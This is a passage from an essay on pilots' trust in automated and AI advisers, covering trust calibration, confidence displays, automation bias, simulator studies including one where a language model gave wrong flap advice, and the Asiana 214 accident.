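Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, generally find that performance matters, although the recent ones concern people's acceptance of AI more than their trust in it. The newest, *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026), is a conference poster covering 40 studies. It finds that people who expect AI to perform well and be useful trust it more and have better attitudes towards it, and that this trust and these attitudes predict their intention to use it. The poster relates trust to expected performance, which can differ from actual performance.

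In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) combined 287 results on the acceptance of AI, representing more than 119,000 people. They examined eight characteristics that designers can change, including reliability, transparency and human involvement. They single out capability, the role the AI plays, the breadth of its expertise and its resemblance to a human as influential. Capability fits the reliability view, but role and human likeness have little to do with how often a system is right. Acceptance here means willingness to use AI in place of a person, which few pilots are being asked to consider for their own job.

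In 2011, Peter Hancock and colleagues found that, of the factors they could compare, a robot's performance was the one most strongly associated with people's trust in it. Lyons and colleagues cite this result as consistent with what the F-16 test pilots told them.

### Learning reliability from what pilots can see

The main objection is that pilots never observe reliability directly. They see some of a system's actions, hear about others, and must infer its reliability from these. A later model by Ji Gao and John Lee allows for this. In that model, as Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues explain, trust depends on what the operator believes about the automation's capability, and the interface helps shape that belief.

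In the worked example, a fault that the pilot does not notice would leave trust at 1.00. This is roughly what happened on the China Airlines 747, where the autopilot silently compensated for a failing engine until it no longer could. If the pilot instead mistakes a sensible but unexpected manoeuvre for a fault, trust falls to 0.70 even though the system worked correctly.

Even a pilot who notices everything may see too few cases to judge how reliable an adviser is. Suppose a diversion adviser is right 95% of the time. The chance that its first 20 recommendations are all right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so a pilot who sees a perfect record over 20 diversions can hardly tell it from an adviser that is almost never wrong. The chance of a perfect record falls below 5% only after 59 recommendations for a 95% adviser, and after 299 for a 99% adviser. No airline pilot diverts that often, so pilots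 would depend on simulators, test results and colleagues.

Recent work at the German Aerospace Centre (DLR) suggests that pilots need more than accuracy before they will rely on an automated assistant. Its LOKI project developed an assistant that can recommend diversion airports. According to Military and Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*, pilots also wanted to know why the assistant recommended something and what its limitations were, so that they could check the advice against their own experience. The project concluded that trust develops gradually.

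A defender of the reliability view can accept all this and say that pilots learn from feedback how reliable the automation has been. That would explain why feedback apparently lowered trust in Hawk. But NASA's diversion planner is difficult to explain this way. Pilots trusted it most when it gave its reasons, even though it used the same method to choose airports with every display.

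## The view that trust should match the system, not simply rise

Control, predictability and reliability explain where trust comes from, while the fourth view concerns how much trust a pilot should have. By that standard, pilots' greater trust in NASA's planner was an improvement only if they had trusted it too little before. If a system is weak, a good display lowers pilots' trust in it. The test is whether people follow good advice more often than bad advice.

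### Calibration, resolution and specificity

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review, starts from two opposite failures. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. More trust would not have helped them, though it might have helped some paper mill operators, who rejected automatic controllers that could have been useful.

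Lee and See plot trust against the system's capability. Well-calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Points above the line represent overtrust, which can lead to over-reliance, and points below it represent distrust, which can lead to under-reliance.

Resolution is how far trust changes when capability changes. Suppose an adviser's success rate ranges from 70% to 98% depending on the conditions, but a pilot's trust only moves between 90% and 94%. Trust with such low resolution may be about right on average, but it is little help in deciding when to follow the adviser.

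Trust is specific when it attaches to the right function and the right moment. A pilot with high functional specificity might trust a flight computer to follow a route but be wary of its vertical navigation. A pilot with high temporal specificity also adjusts trust from moment to moment, for example trusting a recommendation less when the weather report behind it is an hour old. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) likewise argue that people need to recalibrate their trust in AI advice when its performance fluctuates.

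People differ in how well they make these adjustments. Lee and See cite studies in which some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability, while other people's changed relatively little. Trusting people are not necessarily careless. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but say this needs further investigation.

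No single level of trust suits every system. Beltrão and colleagues propose moderate to high trust as a general target, but even moderate trust is too much for a system whose advice is usually wrong.

### An adviser that is worse in icing

Suppose an adviser is right 98% of the time in routine conditions, which make up 80% of cases, and 70% of the time in icing, which makes up the rest. Its overall success rate is

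0.80 × 98% + 0.20 × 70% = 92.4%.

A pilot who trusts the automation at 92% throughout matches its average reliability, but that trust is 6 points too low in routine conditions and 22 points too high in icing.

How much this matters depends on how well the pilot would do alone. Suppose the pilot alone would choose well 90% of the time in routine conditions and 80% in icing, and follows the adviser whenever their trust in it is higher than their own success rate in those conditions. The table shows what happens over 1,000 decisions, 800 routine and 200 in icing.

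| Pilot's trust in the adviser | Good decisions, routine | Good decisions, icing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% throughout | 784 (follows it) | 140 (follows it) | 924 |
| 85% throughout | 720 (decides alone) | 140 (follows it) | 860 |
| 75% throughout | 720 (decides alone) | 160 (decides alone) | 880 |
| 98% in routine conditions, 70% in icing | 784 (follows it) | 160 (decides alone) | 944 |

The pilot who trusts the adviser at 85% does worst. This pilot may have seen it fail in icing and now trust it a little less in all conditions, so they reject its advice in routine conditions, where it performs better than they do, and still follow it in icing, where it performs worse.

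Raising or lowering trust uniformly does not produce the result in the last row. The pilot needs to know that the adviser is weak in icing and to recognise icing when it occurs. A pilot who can do both makes 56 bad decisions instead of 76 with the same adviser.

### Instructor pilots and an icing aid

The best experiment on this question with pilots also concerns icing. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice in flight. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both make an aircraft stall but call for roughly opposite responses, so following a wrong diagnosis can make things worse.

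Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half of them knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence, meaning its estimate of how likely it was to be right. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, reports that the overall reliability was 70% and that the display showed the confidence for the current encounter and the previous ones.

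The pilots with updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. According to Price, the pilots who knew only the overall figure made twice as many errors on the main task and were more likely to follow the aid when it was wrong, especially when they were busy.

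In the icing example, one group could use the overall figure to estimate the aid's average accuracy, while the other could use the confidence display to judge the aid in each encounter. McGuirl and Sarter describe this as better calibration, not higher trust. If an aid is wrong in three cases out of ten, better-calibrated pilots might well trust it less.

It is less clear how much of the pilots' attention the display took up. They also had to watch a panel for equipment failures, which occurred once per session, and both groups missed all of them. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display added no burden. Price reasonably objects that the measure can't show a difference when both groups miss every failure. A display that took up a lot of attention would have produced the same result.

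### Knowing why an aid makes mistakes

Feedback about a system's weaknesses does not always make people more careful. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students viewed slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave its judgment.

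The students at first assumed that the aid was trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless they had learned why it might err. Those who knew the reason had more trust in the aid and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

One interpretation is that people excused the aid's errors because they had been given a reason for them. An error with a known cause looks like an exception, while an unexplained one could mean that the aid is broken. The F-16 pilots who blamed faults in their collision avoidance system on the hardware may have reasoned the same way. This reasoning helps when the aid is better than its user, because it stops people from abandoning the aid after one mistake, but it does harm when the aid is poor.

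Knowing why an aid makes errors probably helps people find them only if they can recognise the cause when it is present. Pilots who learn that an adviser ignores ice on the runway know when to check it. If they learn instead that it makes mistakes because the weather is hard to predict, they can explain every past failure but still don't know which recommendation to doubt next. The students' higher reliance on aids that did not deserve it suggests that the reasons they received were more like the weather explanation.

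### A confidence display for air combat

SoarTech's display for pilots supervising a dogfighting agent applied something like McGuirl and Sarter's idea to air combat. It showed the agent's estimated chance of winning, for example 75%, and the agent's assessment of its own position in the pilot's helmet-mounted view. The display's colour indicated whether the agent or the pilot was flying.

An outside assessor estimated the chance of winning. This helps because an agent that misreads the fight may also misjudge its own chances, but the assessor has only the information in the agent's record. Taylor concludes that a good estimate would probably need to combine the outside assessment with the agent's own, and warns that different agents do not supply equivalent data.

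Even if the displayed figure is accurate, pilots still need to know their own chance of winning, which they have to guess because the display doesn't show it. They would also struggle to check the figure from experience, since 20 fights are too few to reliably tell a 75% chance from a 60% one.

Another approach is to show pilots a cue only when their trust is poorly calibrated. Okamura and Yamada, in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, point out that many researchers have studied continuous transparency but few have studied how to detect and correct poor calibration. Taylor summarises their experiment, which compared four types of cue with no cue. All four improved calibration, and Okamura and Yamada advise showing a cue only when the person's trust clearly needs correcting. Some of SoarTech's pilots similarly asked to see the position indicator only when they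 were on the defensive, and the approach might also suit pilots who object to calibrating their trust during an emergency. But the software would have to infer the pilot's trust from ambiguous behaviour.

Taylor reports pilots' early reactions to the SoarTech display but does not compare their decisions with and without it. The best recent experiments on decisions made with modern machine learning come from outside aviation.

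### Recent experiments with AI advice

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people recruited online to judge from a short profile whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Each participant made 40 judgements for a bonus and learned after each one whether it was correct. Most had advice from a machine-learning model (a random forest). The researchers chose the cases so that the model was wrong in 8 of the 40.

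The researchers compared four kinds of advice. One group saw only the model's answer, and a second also learned that the model was right 80% of the time. A third group saw the model's confidence in each answer, calculated from the votes of the model's decision trees.

The fourth group received a statement of strength or weakness. To produce it, the researchers trained a second, simpler model to predict where the main model went wrong. The second model sorted people into groups with similar characteristics, and participants saw how often the main model was right about people in the same group.

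| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 78.0% |
| The answer alone | 79.0% |
| The answer and the overall 80% figure | 79.6% |
| The answer and its confidence | 82.5% |
| The answer and the model's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than a separately recruited group who got no advice. They were also the only ones to beat the model's own score of 80%. People who saw just the answer would have done slightly better by copying it every time.

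The overall 80% figure raised the odds that people followed the model by about a third, with similar increases for right and wrong answers, though the increase for wrong answers was not statistically significant. The confidence figure roughly doubled the odds of following a right answer but barely changed compliance with wrong answers. The statement about similar people had much the same effect as the confidence figure.

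That last result combines two opposite effects. The researchers had arranged for the confidence to be suitably low in half of the model's errors and misleadingly high in the other half. Compared with people who saw the answer alone, when confidence was low, the odds of following the wrong answer were 39% lower for people shown the confidence figure and 45% lower for those shown the statement about similar people. When confidence was high, the odds were 2.8 times and 1.9 times those of people who saw the answer alone. Behzad and colleagues think the statement about similar people calibrated trust slightly better, but the difference between the two groups was not significant.

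Participants' ratings of how much they trusted the model did not differ significantly between the groups. A trust questionnaire would therefore have missed the effect on their decisions.

In *Dynamic Trust Calibration*, a Dartmouth College dissertation, Henrique (2026) also reports that people performed significantly better when they had an indicator designed to help them calibrate their trust. Performance also improved when they had a decision agent based on the same measure. But Henrique warns of risks when people build such signals into their decisions.

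Explanations of how a model works have a weaker record. Behzad and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Daehwan Ahn and others in which making a model interpretable did not robustly improve trust, while information about its accuracy did. They also cite an earlier finding that too much information about a model led people to follow its decisions more often, whether those decisions were right or wrong. None of this work tested pilots, and a wrong guess about a stranger's income is much less serious than a stall. An online worker with no special expertise probably depends more on a confidence figure than a captain who can look at the weather radar.

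### Whether the confidence is itself accurate

Confidence displays may only move the problem, because pilots then have to decide whether to trust the displayed confidence. The misleading cases in the income experiment support this objection, as does the design of the earlier experiments. As Price points out, McGuirl and Sarter defined system confidence as "an accurate system-generated prediction of its own accuracy". Their experiment shows that pilots can use an accurate confidence figure, but it doesn't show how they would respond to an inaccurate one.

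In the icing example, the pilot who knows that the adviser is weak in icing makes 160 good decisions out of 200 by ignoring its recommendations there. If a display marked half of those 200 recommendations as high confidence, the pilot could follow these and decide alone on the rest.

- If the adviser is right in 95% of the high-confidence cases, the pilot makes 95 + 80 = 175 good decisions.
- If the mark is meaningless, the adviser is right in only 70% of them, and the pilot makes 70 + 80 = 150.

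The meaningless display makes this careful pilot worse off, although it would still help a pilot who had been following every recommendation and making 140 good decisions. The careful pilot would be right 80% of the time alone, so the display helps this pilot only if the adviser is right in more than 80% of the cases it marks as high confidence. A somewhat informative display can fall short of that.

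The confidence figure, like the pilot's trust, also needs resolution, which means it should change when the system's reliability changes. A display that showed 92% on every flight would be correct over the long run but useless in icing.

With machine learning, a confidence score can also be wrong in the situations where pilots most need it. Behzad and colleagues note that the score is only a mathematical output that reflects the model's training data and doesn't account for why the model might be wrong. A system trained on European winter storms could therefore assign high confidence to a bad recommendation in a tropical cyclone. Predicting a model's errors is also hard. When Behzad and colleagues used a second model to predict whether the first was right, its predictions were correct only 66% of the time.

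People seem to take such figures at face value. Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each and asked whether a target was present. An aid gave the chance of a target as 75%, 50% or 25%, and these figures matched how often targets appeared. With clear images, students reported a target in about 18, 13 and 8 of the 24 cases at each confidence level, and the true numbers were 18, 12 and 6.

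Spain and Bliss saw a drawback in this. Students reported a target in 63% of the empty images when the aid's confidence was 75%, compared with 26% when it was 25%. The researchers liken this to using the aid as a substitute for thinking. But only 6 of the 24 images were empty at 75% confidence, compared with 18 at 25%, so the rates amount to about four and five false alarms, respectively. It also makes sense to report a target on weaker evidence when targets are common.

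More worryingly, the aid's reputation affected the students' answers. The experimenters told some students that the aid was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete, although both versions gave equally accurate confidence figures. When the images were poor and the confidence was 75%, the first group reported a target in 20.3 of 24 cases and the second in 17.8. Pilots might similarly trust a "75%" more when it appears on a display from a manufacturer they admire.

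In some tasks, confidence figures may make no difference. Price tested them with an aid for choosing a prescription drug plan, including a version that expressed confidence through facial expressions. Trust and performance did not differ between people who saw confidence information and people who did not. Price had distinguished tasks that are hard because people lack information from tasks that are hard because they have too much to compare, and argued that an extra figure cannot help with the second kind. Identifying ice on an aircraft is mostly the first kind. Choosing a diversion airport can be either, depending on how many airports are in range and how much time the crew has.

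### Raising trust and sorting advice

The kinds of feedback that raised trust or reliance most clearly are mostly not the ones that helped people tell good advice from bad.

| Feedback | Effect on trust or reliance | Effect on sorting good advice from bad |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | People followed the AI more often | Little; compliance rose about equally for right and wrong answers |
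| Reasons for a recommendation | Trust in NASA's planner rose | Mixed; helped in several experiments on transparency, but NASA's did not test it |
| Why the system can err | Trust and reliance rose | Doubtful; they rose even when unwarranted |
| Confidence in the current case | No significant change in reported trust in the income experiment | Good when the figure was accurate, harmful when it was misleadingly high |
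| Success rate in similar cases | No significant change in reported trust in the income experiment | Similar to confidence |

The rows come from different tasks and people, so the comparison is rough. The confidence row has the best evidence from pilots, but that evidence comes from one experiment with 30 pilots.

The row on reasons is the hardest to judge because a reason's value depends on whether the pilot can check it. "Lyon has a light crosswind" lets a crew compare the adviser's data with the latest wind report and reject the recommendation if the two disagree, whereas "Lyon is the best option overall" gives them nothing to check. Both might raise a trust score equally, so an airline that chose its displays by that score could easily buy one that gives only the second kind of reason.

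## Whether pilots in the loop catch the system's errors

A pilot's veto is useful only if the pilot notices that the system is wrong. The extra trust that comes with involvement is deserved if involved pilots usually notice, but otherwise they may feel protected by a check that rarely works. Most of the evidence is decades old and concerns conventional automation. On the whole, it shows that people who supervise a system or approve its advice miss many of its errors, even errors that a glance at another instrument would have revealed.

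### Bainbridge's irony

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this might happen. Her paper is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She argued that designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but leave the operators every task they could not work out how to automate. The operators usually still have to check that the automation is working and take over when it isn't. People are bad at checking, and automation deprives them of the practice they need to take over.

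Vigilance experiments had already shown that even highly motivated people cannot monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a log, but this does not solve the problem because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

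Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a veteran operator who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner when taking over. Operators learn how the process behaves by working with it, and they struggle to recall knowledge they seldom use. They also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment, which takes time to work out. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. Taking over also demands more skill than normal operation, since it usually means that something has already gone wrong.

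Much of this describes a pilot on the loop, who monitors the system. A captain who approves each diversion does more than monitor, but one of Bainbridge's points applies to approval as well. If a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. They can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". A captain could probably see that a proposed airport lies under the storm, but would find it much harder to see that the adviser had misjudged the airport it ranked fourth and so missed a better option.

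Her remedy was to have the computer make decisions using methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even when another method would be technically more efficient. Machine-learning systems will rarely meet that condition.

### Losing track of the situation

In 1995 Mica Endsley, whose theory of situation awareness Chen later used for the transparency levels, tested part of this argument with Esin Kiris. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey. Some did all the work themselves, some had full automation, and others shared the decision with an expert system in various ways. When the system failed, they had to decide alone.

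People who had been using full automation took longer to decide after the failure and had poorer situation awareness. They knew the basic facts but were less clear on what they meant. The loss was smaller when people had kept a part in the decision. Endsley and Kiris blamed it mainly on people passively following decisions instead of actively working them out.

This is good support for keeping pilots involved, but the expert system's failure was obvious, so the experiment showed only how well people cope once they know they can't rely on it. It didn't show whether they would notice a system recommending the wrong airport with no sign of a fault.

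In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues looked for the same pattern across 18 experiments. They ranked systems by their degree of automation, which rises when a system does more within one of the four stages from gathering information to acting, or takes on a later stage. A higher degree of automation improved performance while everything worked and tended to reduce workload, but it also reduced situation awareness and made performance worse when the automation failed. These problems were most likely once a system went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. They summarised the experiments by statistical significance, so their results show the direction of the effects more reliably than the size.

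This boundary falls roughly between classes 1A and 1B in EASA's scheme, because a system that offers a shortlist has already made part of the choice. The crew has full authority over the final decision in both classes, but if the pattern holds for modern AI, that authority alone will not preserve a pilot's ability to recognise a bad recommendation.

### When the computer proposes first

The timing of advice can matter even when the pilot makes every decision. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, had 30 airline pilots reroute flights around bad weather with different versions of a planning tool:

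- In the first version, pilots sketched their own routes and the computer worked out the consequences.
- In the second, they could also set limits, for example on turbulence, and ask the computer for a route that respected them.
- In the third, the computer also proposed a route by itself as soon as it found a problem.

Layton and colleagues studied what they call brittleness. A planning system has an incomplete model of the world, so it can fail in situations its designers did not anticipate. In one scenario, the computer proposed a poor route because its model ignored some of the uncertainty in the weather forecast. Pilots who received this proposal at the start were more likely to choose that route than pilots who had to sketch their own.

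A plausible explanation is that the early proposal changed what pilots looked for. A pilot with a blank map has to work out where the storms might go, but once a route is on the screen, the pilot is more likely to check it for obvious errors and may find none.

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. In 1997 the team reported that an early suggestion affected how dispatchers assessed the situation and compared the alternatives.

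The list of options that the pilots' associations ask for would give the crew more to compare, but the crew would still see it before thinking for themselves. The adviser might protect better against errors by showing the weather and fuel data first and withholding its ranking until the crew has named a candidate. This would take longer, a serious drawback for a crew short of fuel.

### A false engine fire

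*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) studied pilots who flew airliners with computerised displays. It defines automation bias as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of vigilantly seeking and processing information. This bias leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction or warning without checking it or despite evidence against it. Complacency, a closely related idea, means checking a system too little because it has usually worked.

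Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes the best-known test from this research. Pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While the pilots were preparing, the researchers reminded them that the aircraft had five indicators of an engine fire besides the crew alerting system. During the flight, the alerting system gave a false fire warning. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that this message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

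These pilots were fully in the loop, since the alerting system could not shut anything down itself. They had the information to catch the error and knew the right policy, but did not apply it under pressure. Acting on the warning was less foolish than it looks, because a crew that ignores a real fire may lose the aircraft, while most airliners can fly safely after shutting down a healthy engine. Still, the pilots themselves thought it was the wrong choice once they had time to think.

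Mosier and colleagues report that pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This could stop them learning from the mistake. A pilot who recalls that the other indicators confirmed the fire will see nothing to correct, and an airline that relies on pilots' own reports may not hear about the problem.

In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka describes a simpler experiment that shows how much an aid can change people's attention. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever something happened. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The researchers told this group that the gauges and map were always right but the aid could be wrong. The aid failed to report six of the 100 events and gave false instructions on another six.

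| Average number of events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Handled correctly, out of 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed, out of 6 that the aid did not report | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| False instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | none given |
| Handled correctly, out of all 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid helped overall. Students who had it handled about 11 more of the ordinary events correctly but missed about 6 of the 12 on which it failed. In an aircraft, though, a single missed event may matter more than many small successes.

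The students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, yet they still followed 65% of its false instructions. By the usual definition they trusted it too little, so overestimating the aid cannot explain their over-reliance. Skitka suggested to Aviation Today that people take shortcuts and go with a first impression.

### A language model's advice on flaps

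*A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to today's AI. In it, 23 volunteer pilots flew a simulated Beech G36, a light single-engine aircraft, in two scenarios based on real mountain accidents. The pilots had to take off fully loaded from Telluride, Colorado, on a very hot day, when thin air leaves the aircraft barely able to climb.

The researchers randomly assigned each pilot one of two assistants. One, LISA, compared the aircraft's state with past accidents and gave short alerts without being asked, for example about low airspeed. The other, Claude 3 Opus, a general-purpose language model from 2024, could consult aircraft manuals and other aviation material, but responded only when the pilot asked it something.

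In the first scenario, the engine produced slightly too little power, which only the tachometer showed. The right response was to reject the take-off. About 80% of the pilots with LISA avoided the accident, while every pilot with the language model took off and crashed. In the second scenario, the engine worked normally, and all the pilots with LISA climbed above the mountains, compared with 4 of the 11 with the language model.

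By then, nine of those 11 pilots had stopped using the language model. The other two asked it about the flaps. Most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly extended, and the model wrongly told the pilots that the same was true of the G36, which should have had its flaps up in these conditions. Both pilots followed the advice, lost control and hit the ground. Most pilots in the study already held the same mistaken belief, so the answer removed a doubt that might have prevented the crashes. People probably find it especially hard to catch an error they would have made themselves.

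Arnold and colleagues conclude that a carelessly designed assistant can increase fatal accidents. Their evidence is weak, because no group flew without an assistant, and at least five of the nine pilots who ignored the language model failed the second scenario as well. The two pilots might have crashed anyway. The result does show that pilots with a manual available can accept a false answer that the manual contradicts.

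The case for LISA is stronger, but it had an advantage in the experiment because it draws on accident reports and the scenarios came from accidents. The experiment also did not test how pilots would react if LISA gave a wrong alert. One pilot deliberately ignored its advice and then blamed it for not preventing the accidents. Newer language models probably make fewer mistakes like the flap one, but pilots would then have less reason to keep checking.

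### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The captain was steering by hand during the final approach and relied on the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, to hold the speed. Earlier in the descent, he had selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb. He then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. The crew did not realise that this had put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controlled airspeed.

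The crew had one more chance to restore automatic speed control, though they did not know it. According to an NTSB presentation to its board, the autothrottle would have returned to its speed mode if both pilots' flight directors had been off at the same moment while the autopilot was also off. Pilots at the airline had an informal practice of switching both flight directors off and then turning one back on, but on this flight the two were never off together. Boeing's manuals did not mention that having both off would change the autothrottle's mode.

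At about 500 feet the aircraft sank through the normal glidepath, descending at 1,200 feet per minute with the throttles still at idle. Nobody made the standard callout at that height. At 90 feet, when the aircraft had slowed to 110 knots against a target of 137, the monitoring pilot said "speed" and then added power to go around, but it was too late.

The NTSB said the probable cause was that the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally deactivated automatic speed control, did not monitor airspeed adequately and delayed the go-around. It said the contributing factors included the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, and inadequate descriptions of both in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. According to GBH's *NTSB* (2014), Asiana acknowledged that the crew had failed to monitor the speed but said the pilots had reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft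 fast enough.

The captain was flying the aircraft by hand, which kept him in the loop for the flight path but not for speed. Steering may even have drawn his attention away from the airspeed, which was on the display in front of him throughout. A system for diversions could create the same split if the crew chose the airport carefully but left the fuel calculation to the software.

This was conventional automation, and it worked as designed. The crew misunderstood what the automation was doing, as in many of the incidents that Sarter and Woods collected. One accident also cannot show how often pilots fail to notice what the automation is doing, because crews that notice in time rarely appear in accident reports.

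### When checking makes things worse

Pilots who check a system's advice can also reject good advice, so catching some errors is not enough to make checking worthwhile. Suppose a system gives wrong advice in 5% of cases, and pilots catch 60% of those errors but wrongly override 2% of the good advice. They miss errors in 2.0% of all cases (40% of 5%) and wrongly override good advice in another 1.9% (2% of 95%).

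| How the crew uses the advice | Errors missed | Good advice overridden | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 5.0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Catches 60% of errors | 2.0% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| Catches 20% of errors | 4.0% | 1.9% | 5.9% |

The crew that catches 20% of the errors does worse than one that never checks. If *e* is the adviser's error rate, *f* the share of good advice that pilots wrongly override, and *d* again the chance that they catch an error, checking reduces failures only when

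*d* > *f* × (1 − *e*) / *e*.

With these numbers, the crew has to catch more than 38% of the errors to lower the failure rate. Skitka's students rejected about 35% of the false instructions. A crew that caught the same share of errors would have a failure rate of about 5.2%, slightly higher than if it had accepted everything.

The calculation assumes that every missed error causes a failure, that a crew always finds a good alternative after catching one, and that all failures are equally bad. It also assumes that every wrong override ends in failure, which is harsh because a crew that rejects a good airport will usually land safely at another. If only one wrong override in ten ended badly, wrong overrides would add 0.19 percentage points to the failure rate, and even the crew that catches 20% of the errors would lower its rate to about 4.2%. The assumption about wrong overrides is more realistic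 when fuel is short and the other airports are worse.

The more accurate the adviser, the harder it is for pilots to improve on its results. If it is wrong only 1% of the time and pilots override 2% of its good advice, they cause more failures than it would, even if they catch every one of its errors. A crew that catches 60% of the errors would have to wrongly override less than about 0.6% of the good advice to prevent more failures than it causes. Holding back may also be psychologically difficult. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on people and automation, cites a laboratory experiment in which people felt they contributed too little when the automation was far better than they were. They may then intervene more often than necessary.

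Pilots also deal with equipment failures, sick passengers and situations in which the adviser cannot help. The calculation leaves all of that out, so none of this is an argument for taking pilots out of the cockpit.

### Early involvement, training and practice

Defenders of pilot involvement can reply that this evidence concerns the wrong kind of involvement. The pilots in the fire scenario reacted to a message, and the captain of flight 214 had misunderstood a mode. A crew that follows the decision from the beginning, knows the system's weaknesses and practises without it should catch more errors. Some evidence supports each part of this argument.

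Doing the task by hand again seems to restore attention. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues reported an experiment in which people monitored an automated engine display while doing two other flight-simulation tasks. At first they detected few of the automation's failures. Some of them then had to do the engine task by hand for ten minutes, and they detected significantly more failures once it was automated again. Bainbridge had similarly suggested letting process plant operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that wasn't possible.

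Practice also has to cover the thinking skills that pilots need to judge an adviser. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised it, so their physical skills had held up better than Bainbridge feared. They had more trouble with thinking tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. An hour of hand-flying would therefore do little to prepare a crew to question a proposed diversion.

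In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone and gave them different instructions. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction from the system, but not omission errors, in which they miss an event because the system didn't alert them. It may be easier to teach people to doubt an instruction than to notice that one is missing. Crews were as likely as individuals to make either kind of error, which weakens the case for counting on a second pilot to catch what the first one misses.

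Letting people experience the system's failures may work better than describing them. In a 2008 study by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, 24 people used a decision aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process plant. Those who had seen the aid fail in training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, although the training did not remove the risk completely. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a working system if designers artificially made it fail more often to keep them alert, so such exercises belong in a simulator.

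A sense of responsibility may help too. In the study with the false engine fire, pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. This fits Billings's argument from responsibility, but the researchers found the link only by looking back through their data. Trying to make pilots feel accountable during the experiment made no significant difference. The link may exist because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more.

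Endsley and Kiris's results support early involvement, as does the example of the pilots who sketched their own routes, but it can do more harm than good. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Arye Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer aiding. The operators made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer added to their workload. A crew that works out its own diversion before looking at the adviser's would have an independent check on the adviser's plan, but would also do all the work the adviser was supposed to save.

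These studies show that involvement and training can improve error detection, but none followed working airline pilots over months of using an AI adviser that is almost always right. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to intervene, might need the greatest investment in training. An airline could test its training by including wrong recommendations among many good ones in simulator sessions, then counting how many wrong ones its crews accepted and how many good ones they refused.

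## Whether involvement or feedback does the work

Pilots can't sensibly approve a diversion they know nothing about, so designers who give them more say over a system tend to give them more information too. Cockpit studies often change both at once, so a rise in trust could come from either.

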